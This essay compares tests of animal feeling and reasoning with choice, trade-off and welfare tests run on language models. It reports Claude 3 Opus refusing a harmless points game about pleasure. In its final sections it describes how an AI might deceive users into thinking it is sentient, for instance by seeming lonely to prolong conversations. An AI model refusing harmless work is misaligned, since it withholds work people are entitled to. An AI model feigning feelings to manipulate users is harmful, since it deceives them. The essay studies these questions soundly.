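The physiologist Michel Cabanac gave a reason to take trade-offs more seriously as evidence of feeling. An animal that has to weigh heat against hunger, or safety against sugar, must compare them on one scale. In people, he argued, pleasure and displeasure provide that scale. In his experiments, people choosing between, say, discomfort and a reward tended to choose whatever gave the highest total by their own ratings of pleasantness. If other animals make the same kind of comparison, they may also use pleasure and displeasure. The argument has some force for mammals, because their brains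 are much like ours. It is weaker for bees, which must have some common scale but could be using a quantity they don't feel.

Trade-offs therefore work best as one piece of evidence among several. Jonathan Birch and colleagues used them this way in a 2021 report for the British government on crabs, octopuses and their relatives. They listed eight criteria for sentience, four about the nervous system and its responses to painkillers and four mainly about behaviour, and treated none as conclusive alone. Parliament later included these animals in a new animal welfare law. Researchers have since given trade-off tests to language models, which have no nervous systems to examine.

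For many species, the evidence is less varied than Birch's list requires. *A review of behavioral testing in decapod shrimp (Caridea) and prawns (Dendrobranchiata)* (2025) reports that preference and choice tests are the most common behavioural tests on these animals. Such tests can help a farmer choose a tank or a food, but they provide little evidence of whether a shrimp minds being in the wrong tank.

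### Lame chickens and painkillers

Another of Birch's criteria is whether an injured animal seeks out a painkiller. This bears more directly on whether the animal feels pain, since the drug has no obvious value to an animal that isn't hurting.

Chickens bred for meat grow so fast that many go lame. *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* (1999) reports how long these chickens took to cross an obstacle course. Birds that weren't lame took about 11 seconds, with or without the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds took about 34 seconds without the drug and 18 seconds with it, so badly formed legs don't fully explain their lameness. Carprofen may have helped by relieving pain, but it also reduces inflammation, so it could have loosened stiff joints whether or not they were painful.

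In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, Danbury et al. (2000) taught lame and sound chickens to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one of which contained carprofen, and then offered them both. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamer the bird, the higher the proportion of drugged feed it ate. The sound birds served as a control, because they should have eaten as much of the drugged feed as the lame birds if the drug had simply tasted good.

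The most natural explanation is that the lame birds were in pain and had learned which feed relieved it. They might instead have learned that walking was easier after eating it, in which case they still wanted an effect of the drug, but that effect could have been mobility. Neither explanation requires the birds to have understood anything about drugs, since an animal can learn to favour feed of one colour because it tends to feel or move better after eating it.

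More seriously, the result may be unreliable. *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance* notes that Siegel and colleagues did not reproduce it in 2011. It also cites a study of laying hens by Hocking and colleagues, who concluded that a useful dose was at least 30 milligrams per kilogram. The feed in Danbury's experiment contained 4 milligrams per kilogram. A dose in the feed is hard to compare with a dose in the bird, but the gap gives some reason to doubt that Danbury's birds got much relief. A failed repeat doesn't prove the first result false, particularly if the birds or the method differed. Still, the original has not settled whether lame chickens treat their own pain, though people often cite it as if it had.

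Another design does not require putting the drug in food. The experimenter gives an animal a painkiller in one place and later lets it choose where to go when no drug is available. Robyn Crook (2021) did this with octopuses. After she injected dilute acid into one arm, the octopuses avoided the chamber where they had felt its effects, although they had preferred that chamber before. When she numbed the injured arm with a local anaesthetic in another chamber, they came to prefer that one. Octopuses that had received no acid did not develop a preference for the chamber where they got the anaesthetic, so the drug alone does not explain the injured animals' preference.

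Crook's octopuses could have been following a rule to return to wherever an injury last eased. But to follow that rule, an octopus would have to register the injury as bad, notice when it eased and remember where. Those are most of the things that pain does for a person, and the remaining question is whether the octopus feels pain.

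## Tests that change what an animal wants or has evidence for

A demand test shows how hard a rat will work at a lever that produces food, but not whether it works in order to get the food, since the pressing may have become a habit. To find out, an experimenter can change the supposed reason and leave the rest of the situation alone. A rat that presses because it wants the food should press less once it stops wanting it. An experimenter can also change the subject's evidence. An ape that picks a box because something rattled inside should reconsider its choice if it learns that the noise came from a stone. Researchers have since tried similar designs on AI systems.

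### Rats that go off their food

According to a theory that goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, when a rat learns to press a lever for food, the food only strengthens a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing it, and the rat learns nothing about the food. Köhler had argued against much the same theory in apes. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested it in rats using a method called *outcome devaluation*.

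Adams and Dickinson gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever, and the other kind arrived free whatever they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and used lithium chloride injections to make some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others ill after eating the free ones. When the lever was returned, pressing it produced nothing. Rats that had learned to avoid the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free ones. Both groups had suffered the same illness, so feeling unwell cannot explain the difference.

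The final test had to be run without food. If pressing had still produced pellets, the rat could have tasted one, found it disgusting and learned during the test to press less. Because the rat had never received a bad pellet for pressing, it could press less from the start only by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever produced these pellets and that these pellets were now bad.

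Some simple arithmetic shows why the two theories predict different behaviour. If the rat presses for the sake of the food, then:

value of pressing = chance that pressing brings the food × current value of the food

If it presses from habit, it has only a stored strength for the movement, which changes a little after each press:

new strength = old strength + α × (reward − old strength)

The number α sets how fast the rat learns. Suppose the food is worth 1 and every press brings it. After enough training, the value of pressing and the stored strength are both close to 1, and the rat presses equally often under either theory. Then illness reduces the value of the food to 0. The value of pressing drops to 0 immediately. The stored strength doesn't change until the rat presses again, and if α is 0.1, it is still about 0.35 after ten unrewarded presses. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan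 analysed the contrast in similar terms in 2005.

In 1982 Adams reported that the amount of training affected whether rats kept working for food they no longer wanted. He let some rats earn food with 100 presses and others with 500, then put them off the food. The rats that had pressed 100 times cut back. Those that had pressed 500 times would no longer eat the food, but they went on pressing about as much as rats that still liked it.

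The obvious interpretation is that the pressing began as a way to get food and became a habit. If so, by the end of training a rat in the second group wanted food and may well have known that the lever produced it, but was not pressing for that reason. Davidson distinguished having a reason from acting for it, and here an experiment can test for the difference.

A rat may also keep pressing because it hasn't yet found out that it dislikes the food. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson showed in 1991 that rats made ill once after eating the food kept pressing unless they were allowed to taste it again before the test. Apparently they had to taste it to discover that they now disliked it. Persistence is therefore good evidence of habit only if the animal has already tasted the food and found it unpleasant.

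A rat may also press a lever less because it has come to associate the lever with the food, and finds the lever less attractive once the food is bad. In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues controlled for this by giving rats a single pole that produced one food when pushed left and another when pushed right. After the rats had eaten their fill of one food, they made fewer of the pushes that produced it. Both foods came from the same pole, so its attractiveness could not explain which way the rats pushed.

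Many laboratories have repeated the basic finding, but the effect of long training has been found less consistently. Dickinson's group found it again in rats in 1995, but Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that extensively trained rats could stay sensitive to the food's value when they had learned two actions for two different foods. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson confirmed in 2010 that having such a choice helps prevent habits. Rats also form habits more easily when a timer makes each reward available than when they earn it by pressing a certain number of times.

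The evidence that extra training produces habits is weaker in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that volunteers with extra training kept pressing a button for a snack they had eaten too much of. Sanne de Wit and colleagues then failed to produce such habits in five experiments. In 2022, a joint study by four laboratories, with its design fixed in advance, found no overall effect of the amount of training. So experimenters can't assume that a well-practised act is a habit, and have to run the devaluation test to find out.

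### Horses that ask for a blanket

*Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences* (Mejdell, Buvik and colleagues, 2016) describes how trainers in Norway taught horses to touch boards with their muzzles. A horizontal bar meant "blanket on", a vertical bar meant "blanket off" and a blank board meant "no change". The trainers worked with each horse for 10 to 15 minutes a day and rewarded them with carrots. They sometimes made the horses hot or cold to help them learn what the symbols meant. All 23 horses learned the system within two weeks.

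In the final tests, any choice earned a reward, according to HowStuffWorks' *Horses Can Be Taught to Communicate With Us Using Symbols*. Wanting carrots therefore gave a horse no reason to prefer one board to another, but the weather did. The horses chose to go without a blanket on fine days. EQUUS's *Training horses to choose their own blankets* reports that on a chilly day, 10 of the 12 horses without blankets asked for one and the other two asked for no change. MRCVSonline reports that those two asked for a blanket on later days, one at −12°C and one at 1°C with sleet.

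The weather check is a devaluation test in reverse, because cold makes a blanket worth more to a horse. A horse that just liked one board would have chosen it in all weathers. A young horse named Blue came close to this, because he always asked for a change. Leslie Potter writes in Horse Illustrated that he seemed to enjoy putting the humans to work. Blue may have understood, correctly, that the boards were a way to make people do things. His trainers gave him extra sessions of heat and cold so that he would notice the consequences of his choices.

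Those sessions also weaken the conclusion. During part of the training, only the relevant choice earned a carrot, according to Fort Worth Business Press' *Horses can learn to tell us how they feel*, so a cold horse got a carrot for touching "blanket on". It could have been following a learned rule, "when cold, touch the horizontal bar", rather than touching the bar to get the blanket. Janne Winther Christensen, a Danish researcher on horse behaviour, told Science Norway that horses are very good at connecting signals with consequences. But the testing lasted nearly a year, and if the horses had not valued the blanket itself, they would probably have stopped following a rule that no longer earned extra carrots.

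A better test would swap the meanings of the symbols. A cold horse that wants a blanket should change boards once it finds that the horizontal bar now gets its blanket taken off, while a horse following the old rule should be slow to change, especially if every choice still earns a carrot.

Handlers could also have cued the horses, as von Osten did with Clever Hans, since they could see the weather too. Pfungst's precaution would work here, with a handler who can't see which board is which. One of the researchers, Knut Bøe, told EQUUS that the horses generally wanted blankets less often than their owners would have liked, which is slight evidence against cueing. If handlers who shared the owners' views had been cueing the horses, one would expect the horses to have asked for blankets more often.

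### Chimpanzees that change their minds

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues changed the evidence available to chimpanzees, rather than the value of food, as with the rats, or the weather, as with the horses. At a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, they hid a piece of apple in one of two boxes. A chimpanzee got a clue about one box and chose, then got a clue about the other box and could choose again.

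In the first experiment, the strong clue was a window through which the ape could see the apple, and the weak clue was a rattle when the experimenter shook the box. Some trials began with the strong clue and others with the weak one. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the summary of a later talk on the work, reports that fifteen chimpanzees took part in this experiment and the next. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often when the first clue had been the weak one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand experiments.

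An ape would have switched in both kinds of trial if it always followed the latest clue, and in neither if it always stuck to its first choice. The researchers also fitted computer models to the choices, and Superinteressante's *Macacos racionais?* reports that the results counted against guessing, instinct and a bias towards recent clues as explanations. Briefly's *The evolution of rationality* reports that the apes followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases.

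The second experiment makes it unlikely that the apes merely trusted their eyes over their ears. They could see only scraps of food in one box, while the other box rattled. The rattle was now the stronger clue, and the apes preferred it. But a fixed ranking of clues could still explain the results so far. A chimpanzee that scored the sight of food at 3, a rattle at 2, scraps at 1 and no clue at 0, then picked the box with the highest score, would make all the right choices without considering why a rattle is evidence of anything. Engelmann accepted this point about the first two experiments, telling Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* that one can revise beliefs "without really thinking about the evidence".

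In the third experiment, the researchers gave the apes strong evidence for one box, weak evidence for a second and none for a third, then took the first box away. The apes mostly chose the second. Engelmann thought this showed that they had kept both pieces of evidence in mind, but the list of scores predicts the same choice, because the second box has a score of 2 and the third has 0. In the fourth experiment, the apes heard either the same rattle again or the sound of a second piece of food dropping into the box, and more of them changed their minds after the new sound. This suggests that they didn't count the same evidence twice, but it might also mean that the sound of food dropping is a better clue than a rattle.

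The fifth experiment is the hardest to explain with a list of scores. In one version, 22 chimpanzees saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. In the control trials, the screen was transparent, so the apple could have been real. In another version, the ape chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or, in the control trials, a leaf, which could not. The apes switched boxes more often after the picture or the stone than in the controls, even though they had no new clue about the other box. The size of the effect did not clearly differ between seeing and hearing.

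Christopher Krupenye, an outside researcher, told Scientific American (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*) that the results suggest a rather complex awareness. He took no position on what that awareness contains, but thought the chimpanzees might think mainly in pictures.

### Did the stone cast doubt on the rattle?

The fifth experiment matters because of a philosophical argument in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó, 2023), which distinguishes two ways of responding to evidence. A gazelle that hears a suspicious rustle at a waterhole stops believing that it is safe to drink and runs. It responds to the evidence without thinking about it, which Melis and Monsó call *unreflective* responsiveness. A *reflective* animal would also treat the evidence as a reason, and could judge whether it was any good.

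Melis and Monsó use a distinction from the theory of knowledge to test for reflection. Suppose a friend tells you that the bakery is open. If you then find the door locked, you have direct evidence that it is shut, which philosophers call an *overriding defeater*. If you learn instead that she was thinking of another bakery, you have an *undermining defeater*, which removes your reason to think this bakery is open without giving you evidence that it is shut. Melis and Monsó argue that an animal can respond to an undermining defeater only by thinking about its evidence.

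Schleihauf's team designed the stone as an undermining defeater. The stone explains the rattle, so the rattle is no longer evidence of apple, but the box could still contain apple too. Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, briefly object that the new evidence overrides the old. Their objection depends on how the subject understands the task. A chimpanzee might assume that a box holds only one thing, in which case the stone is direct evidence that there is no apple, and the chimpanzee doesn't have to think about the rattle.

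The leaf is a partial answer. If the apes had only assumed that each box held one thing, they should also have abandoned the box after seeing a leaf, since a leaf isn't apple either. They did so less often than after seeing a stone, which suggests that they connected the stone with the noise, although chimpanzees eat leaves, so a leaf may also have disappointed them less. But even an ape that made the connection could have been thinking only about the contents of the box, and concluded that the thing that rattled was a stone. An experimenter might come closer to testing for a thought about evidence by showing the ape that the rattle came from a bracelet on her own wrist, which would reveal nothing about what the box held.

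Niederl and Virányi mainly criticise the earlier experiments that Melis and Monsó relied on. In one, by Akiko Takaoka and colleagues, a person first pointed dogs to food correctly, then sometimes pointed to an empty container, then pointed correctly again. By the last stage, the dogs tended to ignore her, but they followed a new person's pointing. The dogs might have judged her unreliable, but they might equally have stopped associating her pointing with food after several disappointments. Niederl and Virányi argue that this problem is general, because if an animal learns that a source is unreliable by being let down repeatedly, the disappointments alone can explain why it stops following that source.

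One remedy is to test the animal with the same person in a new situation. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues tried this in 2025 with dogs, pigs and two-year-old children. One person always indicated the screen that hid a reward, and another was right only half the time. Both then used a new gesture. According to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, neither the children nor the animals distinguished between the two people. The dogs and pigs may be unable to think about who is reliable, or the task may be too hard or confusing to reveal that ability. The children's failure makes the second explanation more likely.

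Schleihauf's talk also described a new experiment with a competitor. Chimpanzees changed their minds more when they had no evidence and a rival had strong evidence than when they had strong evidence and the rival had none. Chance would produce this result about four times in a hundred, so it is much less secure than the others. The comparison also changes the ape's own evidence along with the rival's, and an ape with no evidence of its own may switch easily whatever the rival knows.

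### Can an animal without language act for a reason?

Davidson's distinction fits the overtrained rats well, but he would not have applied it to them. He held that acting for a reason requires a belief, and he argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that only creatures with language have beliefs.

Davidson argued that to have a belief, one must understand that beliefs can be false. In his example, if I think there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised because I realise that my belief was wrong. He then claimed that a creature can grasp the difference between what it believes and what is true only by communicating with others about a shared world. He admitted that he did not know how to prove this second step, and said only that he had no idea how else anyone could come to grasp this difference.

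The first step is also open to doubt. A dog can expect its dinner, find the bowl empty and look elsewhere, and it may not need to think "I was wrong" for its expectation to count as a belief. Chimpanzees may come closer to what Davidson asked for. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose a cup and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted it more often when they had not seen where the food went. Together with the stone and the picture, this is some evidence that apes treat their own guesses as more or less likely to be wrong. Davidson could reply that being unsure doesn't require the concept of error. But if he would accept only speech as evidence of that concept, no experiment on an animal that can't speak could count against him.

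The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock holds that an animal doesn't need language to act for a reason. He takes reasons to be facts, such as the presence of a leopard in the bushes, and thinks an animal acts for a reason when it acts in light of such a fact to pursue its own aims. A critic can ask how such an animal differs from a thermostat, which also responds to facts.

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed that behaviour is intentional if it depends both on a desire for the result and on a belief that the act will bring it about. Outcome devaluation tests for the desire. Experimenters can test for the belief by delivering food just as often when a rat doesn't press the lever, and rats then press less. Behaviour that seems to be done for a reason can fail such a test. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus where a food cup moved away twice as fast as they ran towards it,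 and came to them if they ran away. The chicks kept chasing the cup, unable to adjust their running to its result.

Susan Hurley defended a position between Davidson's and a generous reading of the rats' behaviour. She argued that animals can have reasons of their own that work only in certain situations, as "islands" of rationality. One of her examples was Sheba, a chimpanzee Sarah Boysen had taught to read numerals. Boysen showed Sheba two dishes of sweets and gave the one she pointed at to another chimpanzee. Sheba had to point at the smaller pile to get the larger, but she kept pointing at the larger. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, Sheba pointed at the smaller number. On Hurley's view, Sheba could act for a reason with numerals but not with sweets in front of her.

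Hurley's position fits the experiments best. The rats with little training pressed because of what pressing would bring, and nothing suggests that they could have used the same knowledge for anything else. The horses' choices suited the weather, but touching one of three boards is very different from the kind of communication Davidson had in mind, and their reason is uncertain because they were given carrots in training. The chimpanzee study bears mainly on reasons for belief, because the apes presumably wanted the apple throughout and the researchers didn't vary whether they did.

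Some philosophers require more than Hurley does. Maria Alvarez, whose position Niederl and Virányi discuss, asks whether an animal responds to a fact merely as a fact or as something that counts in favour of what it does. A rat can pass the devaluation test without any view on whether the pellets' badness is a reason to stop pressing. Niederl and Virányi suggest looking for animals that learn from others that a source of information is unreliable, without having been misled by it themselves. If such an animal ignored the source when first encountering it, its own past experience of being misled could not explain the behaviour.

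## Choice and trade-off tests given to language models

Language models can talk, so they would pass Davidson's first test for having beliefs, but their fluency makes their reasons harder to study. Some researchers have therefore borrowed methods designed for animals that can't talk.

An experimenter cannot starve a language model or give it a shock, and can only tell it that a choice will hurt or cost money. The model's choices are also harder to interpret than those of the hermit crabs in Elwood and Appel's electric shock study, because its training text includes many descriptions of people putting up with pain to get something, and may well include the hermit crab study itself. A model could use these descriptions to choose as a person would, whether or not the threatened pain matters to it.

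### Points against pain

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, turned the motivational trade-off test into a short game. They asked nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points, and told them to get as many points as possible. In a control version, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs. The experimenters then added that picking 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain". In one version they rated the pain from 1 to 10, and in another they described it in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". A model could avoid the pain by picking 2 and getting one point fewer.

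The table shows how many times out of 50 six of the models gave up points at some of the numbered pain levels.

| Model | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 6 | Level 8 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 35 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 30 | 39 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Command R+ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
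| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first three models look much like the crabs and bees in that they accepted slight pain for a point but refused worse pain. Gemini 1.5 Pro would not accept any pain. Keeling and colleagues suggest that its developer's safety training taught it to avoid anything that sounds dangerous, which could hide a more graded response.

The pattern of choices often changed when pain was described in words instead of numbers. GPT-4o gave up a point to avoid level 1 pain in only 2 of 50 runs, but did so in 45 of 50 when the pain was "extremely mild". Llama 3.1 405b sometimes avoided pain at levels 9 and 10, but never avoided "excruciating" pain. Command R+ almost always avoided "extremely intense" pain, but almost always accepted "excruciating" pain for one point. Keeling and colleagues think these models did not register the differences between the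 words as intended. The description is the only stimulus in this game, whereas a crab gets the same shock whatever the experimenter calls it. Irregular choices also occur in tests that don't involve pain. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites work by Cedro and colleagues that found irregular boundaries when models chose between money and comfort.

In a second experiment, picking 2 brought pleasure. GPT-4o started giving up points for it at level 5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs that offered "extremely intense" pleasure. In one refusal, it wrote that it did not want to endorse "addictive substances or behaviors". If that explanation is accurate, the model misread a game about points as a request to approve of something harmful.

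Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models represent in detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people. They leave open whether those representations motivate the model itself or only help it to imitate human choices. The game can't distinguish between these, and imitation is easy here because anyone asked to complete the text would guess that pain rated 9 out of 10 is supposed to outweigh a point. One of the researchers, Jonathan Birch, said in Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* that "we don't actually have a comprehensive test for AI sentience." He and his colleagues say the results do not establish a realistic possibility that models feel, but do make the question a priority for further research.

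### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they liked with how they behaved. They first asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 favoured AI and creativity.

The researchers then described four rooms to each model. The rooms opened off a hallway, and each held 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had letters with coding problems, repetitive tasks or harsh criticism of the model, one type per room. After a tour, the model could move between rooms, read letters or wait. The researchers told it only that it was "an AI agent reading letters", and shuffled the rooms between sessions.

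They also ran versions with coins. In one, after a model had read four letters, they gave it 200 coins and told it that each entry now cost 20 coins for its favourite room and 2 for the room of criticism. In the other, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the room of criticism earned 20. They ran ten sessions of each version with each model. The table shows the average share of letters that came from the favourite room. A model choosing at random would score about 25 per cent.

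| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, the two newer models behaved as their earlier answers had indicated. Sonnet 4 started every session in its favourite room, and Opus 4 did so in nine sessions out of ten. Sonnet 3.7 showed no clear preference among the rooms.

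Tagliabue and Dung argue that the preferences also persisted when prices were introduced, because a tenfold difference should have driven visits to the favourite room towards zero and did not. This argument is the weakest part of the study. The coins bought nothing except entry, and Opus 4 never finished a session with a recorded balance below 128 of its 200. A model could also pay once and read all 20 letters. Pushing a heavy door tires a mink, but nothing suggests that spending these coins was a burden to the models. Opus 4 read more of its favourite letters when it had to pay for them, six per session instead of 4.6, because it read more letters overall.

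When entering a room earned coins, Sonnet 3.7 kept going in and out of the room that gave the most, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. It may have wanted coins, or it may have assumed that collecting them was the point of the exercise, as in most games with coins. In one session, Opus 4 noticed the same opportunity, wrote that it needed to resist the temptation, and spent most of the remaining time in the hallway. Tagliabue and Dung reasonably take such differences as evidence that the letters still influenced some models. They also acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were worth.

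Tagliabue and Dung generally look for agreement between measures. If a model's statements and behaviour agree across many conditions, the best explanation may be that both reflect the same preference. This argument is strongest when the measures could easily have disagreed. A mink's pushing and its cortisol come from different parts of its body, but the Claude models' stated interests and choices of room are both text from the same system, so a tendency to produce text about consciousness would show up in both. Tagliabue and Dung are willing to call such a tendency a preference in a modest sense, and they found one in two of the three models.

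The researchers found much less stability when they gave these models and one other a wellbeing questionnaire adapted from one for people. It had 42 statements and was scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178, and its scores varied little when they repeated the same prompt. But its average rose to 204 when they asked it to put its answers in a code block. Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 210 to 253 after they had it judge whether a sad fictional conversation was fit for a newspaper. Such irrelevant additions significantly changed the score in 16 of 19 comparisons.

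The answers were nevertheless consistent within each condition. Tagliabue and Dung compare this pattern to a radio that jumps from one clear station to another. An experimenter who used only one wording would have found consistent scores and could easily have mistaken them for a sign of stable wellbeing.

### A ranking of 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the larger claim that models develop coherent values as they become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models, asked which event they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B".

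To turn the answers into a ranking, they assumed that a model's value for each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average value μₓ and variance σₓ², and y has μᵧ and σᵧ², then:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ gives the proportion of a normal bell curve that lies below a given number. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers found the averages and variances that best fitted each model's answers, then checked how well these predicted other answers.

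They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. The largest models did so in fewer than 1 per cent. Later models also give orderly answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of this kind to seven models in four subject areas, and the rankings predicted about 94 per cent of new choices.

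This is good evidence that the answers are not random, but an orderly ranking need not reflect what the model values. A program that always picked the alphabetically first description would never produce a cycle, and a ranking would predict its choices perfectly. Nobody thinks the large models are doing that, but they could be ranking outcomes by how good most writers would think them. A more capable model would do this more consistently because it understands the descriptions better.

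Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, because some models favour whichever option comes first. If a question were asked only once, a model that always answers "A" might seem to prefer parrots just because they were listed first. When both orders are combined, that model chooses each outcome half the time and counts as indifferent. This is sensible, but it means that the final ranking doesn't show how much the order mattered.

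Requiring a model to answer "A" or "B" can also create a pattern, because a model with no preference must still pick one. If it leans very slightly towards one option, repeating the question will turn that lean into a difference in the ranking. This matters for the paper's more alarming results, including some in which models appeared to value certain people's lives above others'. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that such differences largely disappeared when they allowed a neutral answer.

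A language model's choices can be inconsistent even when the prompt and the order of the options stay the same. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether these inconsistencies were random noise around a single ranking, and found that they had more structure than noise would produce. The paper's explanation is that a model may have several rankings, which can produce cycles in its preferences that are systematic even if they are rare. Suppose that one ranking puts x above y above z, a second puts y above z above x, and a third puts z above x above y. Each ranking is coherent, but a model that followed each a third of the time would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x two-thirds of the time.

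*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem when models judged how much another person would pay for things. No single set of values could reproduce the models' answers. Some inconsistency may therefore come from how models handle questions about value, whether the values are their own or someone else's.

A ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' fitted preference rankings and their behaviour. If a model says it prefers an outcome but doesn't act differently to bring it about, an animal researcher would doubt that it wants the outcome. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food it no longer likes passes a harder test than answering questions about preferences, because it has to change what it does.

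### Anthropic's welfare assessments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has included tests like these in its *system cards*, the documents it publishes about each new model's abilities and risks. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 had a chapter on welfare. Anthropic offered the model pairs of tasks, including harmful ones, and let it opt out. The model preferred over 90% of the useful or neutral tasks to opting out, and showed a strong aversion to harmful ones. Anthropic said it was not confident that such tests reveal anything meaningful about a model's welfare. It later gave Claude Opus 4 the ability to end abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the model has welfare.

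Later system cards have also covered welfare. Anthropic (2026) made it part of the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, alongside tests for sabotage and for whether the model knows it is being tested. For Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, the company tested the model's choices between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600 artificial ones. *Task Preferences*, a set of published notes on that card, reports that a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether a model chose it. Mythos Preview's choices followed difficulty more closely than any earlier model's, and it was the first to show a significant preference for tasks that gave it more freedom to act.

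Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so training should produce a preference for helpful and harmless tasks. That preference can still be real, just as a sheepdog bred and trained to herd still wants to herd. But if the training rewarded models for picking such tasks when asked, the test may show only that the training worked. The preference for difficult tasks is more surprising, although developers also reward models for completing long and difficult jobs.

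Anthropic also looks for agreement between measures. *Model Welfare*, from the same notes, reports that Mythos Preview's choices correlated with measurements of emotion concepts inside the model, which made Anthropic slightly more confident in them. *Section 5* concludes overall that Mythos Preview was probably the most psychologically settled model Anthropic had trained, with no clear cause for major concern. Anthropic remained deeply uncertain whether the model had any welfare to assess.

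The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Opus 4.7 answered welfare questions as if it had been trained to answer them, and he reported that Anthropic was investigating. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, he added that Opus 4.7 had seemed to warn that its self-reports in these assessments could not be trusted. If he is right, the model's cheerful answers may reflect only its training. But the warning also came from the model, so it can't settle whether those self-reports are reliable.

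Anthropic's cards also record how much the model's answers depend on context. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 put the chance that it is a *moral patient*, a being whose interests matter morally, at 41 per cent. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the estimate fell to between 15 and 35 per cent after the model read a draft of the card and internal documents. He calls that stacking the deck. The drop could equally be a sensible response to new information, and we can't tell which from the figures alone.

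### The gaming problem

Before he worked on the points game, Birch had explained why results like these are hard to interpret. In a 2023 *Aeon* essay on how to tell whether an AI system is sentient, he and Kristin Andrews start from the markers of sentience that scientists look for in animals (quoted in YFile, 2023). A language model can show these markers because it learned from people who have feelings and write about them. Birch calls this the *gaming problem*.

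The gaming problem can arise without any intention to deceive. A model that has learned how people describe pain will describe pain well and make the choices that go with it. Deception would make the problem worse. Even if a system feels nothing, many objectives "could be well served by persuading users of its sentience", according to the essay quoted in LSE (2023). For example, an app that profits from long conversations could benefit from seeming lonely. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch contrasts AI systems with a mouse, which doesn't know what humans find persuasive.

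Some simple probability shows why the same behaviour can be evidence in one case and not in the other. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on this ratio:

chance of the behaviour if the subject feels ÷ chance of the behaviour if it does not

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crab would trade off shocks against shells with probability 0.8 if it feels pain and 0.2 if it doesn't. Seeing the trade-off should then multiply the odds that the crab feels pain by 4, the ratio of the two probabilities. A model trained on human writing might make the trade-off with probability 0.8 whether or not it feels pain, in which case seeing it should leave the odds unchanged. For the same reason, a model's denial that it feels anything is poor evidence when its developer trained it to give that answer.

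### What could get round it

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed testing only systems that have had no access to writing about consciousness. Such a system could not copy its answers from that writing, but Keeling and colleagues point out that a language model trained without the relevant words probably couldn't understand the questions.

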